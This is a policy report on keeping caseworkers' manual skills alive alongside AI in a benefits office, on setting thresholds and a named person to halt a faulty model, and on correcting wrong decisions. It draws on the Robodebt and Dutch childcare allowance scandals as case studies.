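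Experiments suggest how the harm might arise. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used AI more when asking for help cost them less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, which would explain some of the difference. Later performance was more closely linked to how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *Brainrot* (2026), an overview of such research, cites a study of 52 novice software engineers among its reasons for concern about people who learn with AI.

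*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites earlier work which found that assistants that hold back the answer can prevent the loss of skill, although people who used them did no better than people who learned without AI.

The simplest precaution for a benefits office is to have new caseworkers decide claims without AI for their first three months, with a colleague checking. If each claim takes 30 minutes instead of the six needed for a review, this adds 364 hours of work, or about £8,000, for each new caseworker in the example office. A beginner will take longer than 30 minutes, so the actual cost will be higher.

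### Ways to keep the skill

Caseworkers who decide every proposed refusal from scratch already get plenty of practice, at about 60 claims each a week, and only need some proposed grants added. An office where caseworkers review each recommendation in six minutes has to arrange practice for them. The costs below assume that a caseworker costs £40,000 a year, or about £22 an hour, and count only the time beyond ordinary review.

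| Remedy | Yearly cost to the example office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every caseworker decides two random claims a week unaided | £46,000 | May be too little for someone who never learned |
| Five caseworkers at a time work by hand, for one week in ten | £160,000 | Takes the equivalent of four people away from reviewing |
| Five permanent specialists work by hand | £160,000 | Only five people keep the skill |
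| Half a day each quarter on the AI's known mistakes | £15,000 | Helps with review more than with manual work |
| Written procedures for deciding a claim by hand | £10,000 to write, then updates | Can't cover unusual claims |
| Twenty reserve staff from other departments practise one day a month | £37,000 | Their own managers may not release them in a crisis |

The two unaided claims seem the most worthwhile option. The office can show the caseworker the AI's recommendation after she has decided, and have a colleague settle any difference. Bainbridge thought that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and this routine provides both. It also gives the office 100 blind decisions a week to compare with the AI's.

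How often people need to practise depends on the task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline within four to six months of training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts about a year. The studies disagree about how much skill people lose, and none concerns casework. Still, annual refreshers look too infrequent. Rotations should last one week, because one-month rotations would leave each caseworker nine months without practice.

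Specialists are worth more than the 350 claims a week they would decide in an outage, because they can take the hardest claims and teach new staff. Reserve staff add more capacity for less money. Twenty of them could decide 1,400 claims a week at the planned speed, if the office has kept their logins and security checks up to date.

Training on wrong outputs has to include unfamiliar errors. In Casner and colleagues' tests, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, possibly because their airlines rehearsed the same few failures. Bainbridge warned against faking machine failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. This is a fair objection to seeded cases, but a minor one for the example office, where adding 100 of them to a week with 500 wrong recommendations raises the apparent error rate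 from 5% to about 6%. The office also tells caseworkers afterwards which cases were tests.

Written procedures are necessary because rules change and people forget them, but procedures can't cover every situation. Bainbridge pointed out that employers train operators to follow instructions, then keep them in the plant to use their own judgement when the instructions don't cover a problem.

Managers can undo any of these remedies. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand for fear that flight monitoring will flag their deviations. According to one comment, many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on ordinary flights. The American and EU regulators address manual flying in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) and EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations*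 (2025), but airlines can decline to follow this guidance. A benefits office should require caseworkers to process some claims without AI and exclude those claims from its speed targets, or the caseworkers who most need the practice will avoid it.

### When the savings become job cuts

Suppose the example office had 143 caseworkers before it bought the AI, enough to decide all 10,000 claims by hand, and then cut 93 posts. It saves £3.7 million a year. The number of claims it can decide by hand falls immediately to 3,500 a week, and keeps falling as people leave.

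If 15% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year and the office replaces them, after five years only about 22 of the 50 will have worked there before the AI was introduced. If the newer ones take 45 minutes a claim, the office can decide about 2,850 claims a week, a fifth fewer than its plan assumes. Voluntary redundancy could make this worse by attracting the most experienced people.

The cuts also remove the time caseworkers need to practice handling claims without AI. An office with no spare hours will cancel this practice first, since no claimant complains when a caseworker skips it.

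The saving appears in the next budget, but nobody sees the lost capacity until the model fails. An office can show both by reporting the money saved alongside the number of claims its present staff could decide in a week without AI. It could also set aside part of the saving to maintain that capacity. The two unaided claims, the quarterly training and the written procedures together cost about £71,000 in the first year, or 2% of the £3.7 million.

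### Switching the AI off for a day

The office can find out how much work it can do without AI by rehearsing an outage. On an ordinary working day, it hides everything the AI produces from caseworkers, including summaries and extracted figures. They sort the day's 2,000 new claims by urgency and decide as many as they can. A manager can turn the AI back on if urgent claims start to pile up. The office records the time each claim takes.

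That afternoon, two experienced caseworkers who took no part in the sorting read 200 of the claims marked as not urgent. They must do this the same day so that anyone in real need still gets help. Over the next few days, colleagues decide 200 of the day's claims again without seeing the first decisions.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
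| Claims decided per caseworker per hour | 2 | 1.5 |
| Claims decided that day | 700 | 525 |
| Wrong decisions among 200 checked | 8 | 12 |
| Urgent claims missed among 200 checked | 0 | 4 |

At this speed the office would decide 2,625 claims a week. The backlog would reach 6,500, the most that managers will accept, after about four and a half working days instead of five. The exit test allowed five days to connect another supplier's model, which is now too long.

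Forty minutes per claim is also close to a more serious limit of 42 minutes, because the office expects 2,500 urgent claims a week and has 1,750 hours to decide them. If caseworkers took 45 minutes per claim, they couldn't decide all the urgent claims, even if they set the others aside.

The average may combine two groups with different training needs. If 25 longer-serving caseworkers took 32 minutes a claim and 25 newer ones took 53, the office would still decide about 525 claims. The longer-serving caseworkers would need little more than their weekly practice, but the newer ones would need to be taught the job.

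The other two results are less precise. With twelve wrong decisions in 200, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 10%, so the office can't yet say that its staff make more mistakes than planned. From the four missed urgent claims in 200, the office can estimate that about 30 of the day's 1,500 supposedly routine claims were urgent, though the true number could be as low as 8 or as high as 75. Even eight would be a reason to rewrite the questions on the claim form and have staff read the rest of the pile that evening.

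The rehearsal, including the checks, takes about 440 extra hours, at a cost of just under £10,000. The office can catch up in two or three days if each review takes six minutes. With ten-minute reviews it would need more than a month, so it should rehearse with a few caseworkers at a time.

A one-day rehearsal can't show how staff would work in the third week of an outage. Some may hurry because they know it ends at five o'clock, and others will lose an hour looking for forms that they would find quickly a week into a real outage. The office should repeat the rehearsal every six months, at least once without warning the caseworkers, and check whether the time per claim falls.

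Many organisations rehearse only by having managers talk through an imagined outage. This is cheap and worth doing first. It can reveal that two managers each expect the other to decide which claims are urgent, or that nobody has a key to the room with the paper forms. But it can't measure how long a claim takes, how many decisions are wrong or whether the newer caseworkers can do the work, because it relies on what the managers already believe about these things. People can badly misjudge such skills. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who thought they were still highly skilled at flying on instruments. When they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, their performance on every one was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

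## Stopping a harmful system and correcting its decisions

An office that can work without its AI can also switch it off when it is harming people. Suppose an update makes the example office's model count regular payments from relatives as income, so that a claimant whose mother helps with her rent looks too well off to qualify. Even though caseworkers review every recommendation, 50 more people a week are wrongly refused. Nobody notices for eight weeks, by which time the error has caused 400 wrong refusals.

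### Thresholds and the person who can stop the system

The office's automatic cut-offs would miss this fault. If caseworkers catch 40% of wrong recommendations, the 50 wrong refusals come from about 83 wrong recommendations, less than 1% of the week's claims. The weekly test on 2,000 closed claims would show about 117 errors instead of 100, but the software stops the model only at 130. The office therefore needs thresholds that don't depend on an average. It should set them before launch, before anyone has a reason to protect the system's savings or their own reputation.

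| What the office finds | Threshold | What it suspends |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in a monthly sample of 400 finished claims | 28, when about 16 is normal | All refusals that rely on the AI |
| Wrong refusals with the same cause | 3 | Refusals of claims with that feature |
| A tribunal ruling or legal advice that the method is unlawful | 1 | Every use of the method |
| Serious harm, such as an eviction, that a wrong decision may have caused | 1 | Similar decisions, until someone has checked them |
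| Claims that the office can't link to a model version | One day's claims | New refusals, until the logs work again |

By chance alone, fewer than one monthly sample in 250 would contain 28 wrong decisions. If the error rate doubled, about three in four would. The second threshold would catch the payments from relatives, provided staff record why they overturned each refusal.

The system should stop when it reaches a threshold, unless a named person decides to keep it running and writes down why. If reaching the threshold only starts a discussion, the system keeps running while whoever raised the alarm has to prove that it is harmful. The named person needs a working off switch, a deputy for nights and holidays, and authority to act without asking the minister, the supplier or the project's director. The head of appeals would be a better choice than the manager who promised that the system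 would save money. Restarting the system should require a second signature from someone outside the project.

### Stopping part of the service

Switching the whole model off would delay payments to claimants the fault doesn't affect. The office would leave 6,500 claims undecided in the first week. About 68% of its claimants are eligible, so some 4,400 people would wait roughly a week longer for their money, even if the office restored the model after a week and caseworkers cleared the backlog the week after.

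In the same week, the fault would wrongly refuse 50 people. If they all appealed and won after three months, they would go without 650 weekly payments in total. If only one in five appealed and the others went without payments for a year, the total would be about 2,200. On these figures, a complete stop costs claimants more than letting the fault run for another week.

The office can keep paying the proposed grants while caseworkers decide all 3,000 proposed refusals from scratch, which takes 1,500 hours. Reviewing the grants that rest on medical evidence takes another 200 hours. The office will pay more wrong grants during this period, but no applicant will lose money because of the model. The model can also keep making recommendations that caseworkers don't see, so engineers still have the evidence they need to find the cause.

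Pausing debt collection and penalties, by contrast, delays no one's benefits. An agency that has good reason to doubt the debts it claims should therefore stop collecting them the same day and investigate afterwards.

### How Robodebt made debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme kept collecting debts for almost three years after its faults became public. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces most of the commission's overview.

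The Department of Human Services (DHS) had for years compared the income people declared while on benefits with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it reviewed the 20,000 or so files with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply exact pay details. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), every investigation involved human intervention.

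Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and most of the predicted savings depended on leaving the officer out. It worked like this:

1. The system sent the person an income figure from the tax office and told them to confirm or correct it online.
2. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.
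3. Wherever the average for a fortnight was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.
4. The overpayments became a debt, to which DHS could add a 10% penalty. It recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or through debt collectors.

The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging his income over the year would give A$500 for every fortnight. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. He would get a bill for A$2,600, plus a penalty of A$260, even though he owed nothing.

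He would also have had to prove it himself. The scheme checked income from as far back as about five years, but the DHS website told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

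None of this needed machine learning. The system had software faults too, but the averaging was simple division that worked as its designers intended, so a more accurate computer would have produced the same false debts.

### The warnings and the end of the scheme

The Attorney-General's Department's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a summary of the report for senior officials, describes how the warnings failed to stop the scheme. DHS ran it, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the law.

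| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DSS lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, which said that calculations wouldn't change |
| 2014 | DHS found that over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Carried on developing the scheme |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilots didn't respond | Dropped a briefing for the head of DHS |
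| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers and then the head of DHS that the process was missing information | Didn't engage with her concerns |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced errors | Fixed some practical problems but kept averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was too little evidence for a debt | Didn't appeal, and kept averaging for everyone else |
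| 2017 | The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report | Never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in draft that the method was not permissible | Never had the advice finalised |

DHS came closest to a stop in 2017, when it suspended averaging from February to August for people who had received a first letter but hadn't completed the review. It also added a manual step before the calculation. But nobody required DHS to settle whether averaging was lawful before resuming it, and over the next three financial years DHS still used it for between 52% and 66% of debts.

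In early 2017, DHS's acting head asked for legal advice on that point. The commission found that his superior told staff to stop working on it because she worried the advice might show the Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful. A department like this needs someone other than its head who can halt a scheme.

Two women eventually took the government to court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. The advice reached the minister five weeks later, and three weeks after that he announced that DHS would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The government closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

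Robodebt was supposed to save A$4.77 billion but saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The minister responsible read out the cost and net loss from the commission's report at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle further claims.

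Two mothers told the commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

### From the stop to the repayment

Once the example office has stopped the refusals, it still has to find the 400 people and put things right:

1. Save the evidence. Suspend routine deletion, copy the logs and the prompt, and ask the supplier in writing to do the same.
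2. Freeze enforcement. Pause deductions, penalties and debt collection in every case the fault may have affected, and call back cases already with debt collectors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that staff don't start or continue recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it.
3. Tell people within days, before the cause is certain. The letter should say that the refusal may be wrong, that the office is checking and that the claimant doesn't have to do anything. Some will have moved, so the office should also phone them and alert advice charities.
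4. Trace every decision since the update that the fault could have changed, including reduced awards.
5. Have people reconsider those decisions from the law and the documents, starting with claimants who have no other income. A missed appeal deadline shouldn't count against anyone.
6. Pay what each person should have received from the original date, with interest. Refund penalties and costs such as bank charges, and correct the record at any agency that received the wrong result.
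7. Publish how many people the office has found, reached and repaid.
8. Add claims with payments from relatives to the test set, and restart the model only when it handles them properly.

If the 400 people have each missed six weekly payments of £100 on average, the office owes them £240,000 before interest. Each further week of delay adds £40,000, as well as rent arrears and other losses that are harder to repay.

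### Records that make tracing possible

To find the affected decisions, the office needs a record of each one that staff can search:

| Record | What the office can find with it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and prompt | Every claim decided after the faulty update |
| Inputs, saved as they were at the time | Claims with regular payments from relatives |
| Recommendation | Claims the AI proposed to refuse or reduce |
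| Reviewer's action and the time she took it | Refusals she accepted, as opposed to those she overrode |
| Reviewer's reason | Refusals that depended on the payments and not on something else |
| Letters, payments and data sent elsewhere | People to contact, and other agencies to correct |

The office has to save a copy of the inputs the model used, because a link to the claimant's current file will show her new address and latest bank statement instead. Under the ICO's draft safeguards, the audit trail should show the key points in the decision and the factors considered at each. The office should also record how a person later reviewed the decision.

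In the eight weeks of the fault, the office sent about 24,000 refusals. Suppose it can use the records to narrow these down to 1,600 where the file included payments from relatives, the new version recommended refusal and the caseworker agreed. Deciding those again would take 800 hours, or just over a week for the twenty reserve staff. Without the records, the office would have to redo all 24,000, which would take the same staff about 17 weeks.

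These files contain bank statements and medical letters, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. The office should restrict access to them and set a fixed date for deleting them. That date should be no earlier than the last day the office can demand repayment. Otherwise, claimants will again have to disprove debts from years for which they have no papers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

A learned model played a part in the Dutch childcare allowance scandal, but probably a smaller one than its reputation suggests. From 2013 the tax authority used the model to score parents' applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and officials examined the riskiest. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

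The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the size of the debts came from how officials and courts read the law. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the allowance covered €10,000 and the parent could prove she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under the strict reading, she could have to repay the whole €10,000, whereas reducing the allowance in proportion would cost her about €420. The highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until October 2019 and then abandoned it, so the statute did not require it.

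Officials added to the harm by stopping payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency. They also treated many parents as fraudulent or grossly negligent, often on little evidence, and then refused them affordable repayment plans.

Officials were already ruining families over small shortfalls before 2013 and would have continued without the model, though they might have picked different families. If the agency had used the same model with a proportionate rule, a false alarm would usually have led to an intrusive check and a small correction. That would still have been discrimination, but far fewer people would have lost their homes or gone deep into debt. Removing only the nationality field would have made the selection fairer but left the ruinous debts in place.

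The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each. More than 69,000 people applied. The compensation agency had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. According to government answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), parliament's upper house, payments averaged about €40,400 and totalled over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

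Even so, the work isn't finished. A March letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), still deals with compensation for additional losses and with giving parents their files. Questions from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, mention the end of 2027 as the target for completing the whole operation. Besides paying compensation, the operation aims to recognise the injustice and help families move on, according to the progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

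Australia acted faster by cancelling every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, without working out who owed something. That was generous to some people who had been overpaid, but a refund doesn't compensate anyone for a lost home. The Dutch assessments try to compensate for such losses, but they take years. About 60% of recognised victims received exactly the €30,000 minimum after the full assessment, so a lighter check might have served most of them equally well. An agency could quickly pay a fixed sum based on its own records and individually assess only those who claim larger losses.

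### Individual review on request

Tracing corrects errors the office knows about. For the rest, claimants need a way to ask for a person to look again. Under the ICO's draft, this begins with the decision itself, which must come with an explanation of that particular case and of how to challenge it. In the example office, it could work as follows:

1. The refusal letter names the factors that decided the claim, such as "monthly payments of £900 from J. Smith, counted as income". It also says whether the office used profiling or data from another organisation.
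2. The claimant can reply online, by phone or in person, and add facts that the office missed. She might send a note from her mother saying that the money is a loan.
3. A trained caseworker who had no part in the refusal gets the original documents as well as the new evidence. She can change the decision herself.
4. She records what she looked at and why she changed the decision or didn't.
5. The office sends the answer within a week if the claimant has no other income. The legal limit of one month is too long for someone who can't buy food.
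6. Every month, a manager sorts the overturned decisions by cause and passes any cause that appears three times to the person who can stop the system.

The draft says organisations should analyse these outcomes, because frequent changes may indicate a problem with the system. An overall count of review requests could easily miss the fault in the example office. If one in five of the 50 people wrongly refused each week asks for a review, that adds ten requests to the usual 300. If the office sorted requests by cause, these would pass the threshold of three within days.

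The other 40 people don't ask. Some never open the letter, and others assume the computer must be right. Some Robodebt recipients confirmed the income figure because it was correct for the year and nobody had warned them how the system would use it. In Michigan, most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be unsafe. An office that corrects only the cases people bring to it therefore leaves most of the harm in place.

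Australia's tribunal rulings had a similar limit. When a member set aside a debt, DHS followed the ruling in that case but ignored it in others. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size, according to the Attorney-General's Department. It recommended that the agency track rulings that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those with wider implications.

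### When the agency won't stop

An agency that ignores its own thresholds may not stop a harmful system until someone outside forces it to. Courts have the strongest powers to do so, but they need a case, and an agency may be able to end a case before a judge rules. In 2019 DHS recalculated the debt of Madeleine Masterton, the first of the two women to sue, in the hope of ending her case before a judge could rule on averaging. The settlement of the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, included a court declaration that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt.

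An agency finds it harder to settle with a group that challenges the whole system. Dutch civil society groups went to court over SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag possible fraud. In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government then abandoned the system. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court stressed that people could neither anticipate the intrusion nor guard against it.

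Auditors and ombudsmen can usually investigate and publish their findings, but they cannot order an agency to stop using a system. Their influence depends on getting honest answers. When Australia's Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, DSS first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then misled him about why it no longer applied. His report found that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 DHS persuaded his successor to remove a section on legality from another report. The commission recommended a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, stronger powers for him to obtain information, and a body to audit automated decisions.

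Data protection regulators in Europe can order an organisation to stop using personal data, but the organisation can appeal. The Austrian case on scoring jobseekers began with such an order. In August 2020 the regulator banned the employment service from using the scores as of January 2021. A court overturned the ban in December 2020, a higher court reopened the case three years later, and judges were still considering it in September 2025.

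Five years is too long for somebody with no income to wait, so outside bodies need a way to protect people while they work out who is right. A court can sometimes grant an interim order. An agency can also agree in advance to freeze enforcement as soon as an ombudsman or regulator opens an investigation into its method. For a debt scheme, the freeze only delays collection. For a service that pays benefits, the agreement should freeze refusals and penalties but let payments continue.
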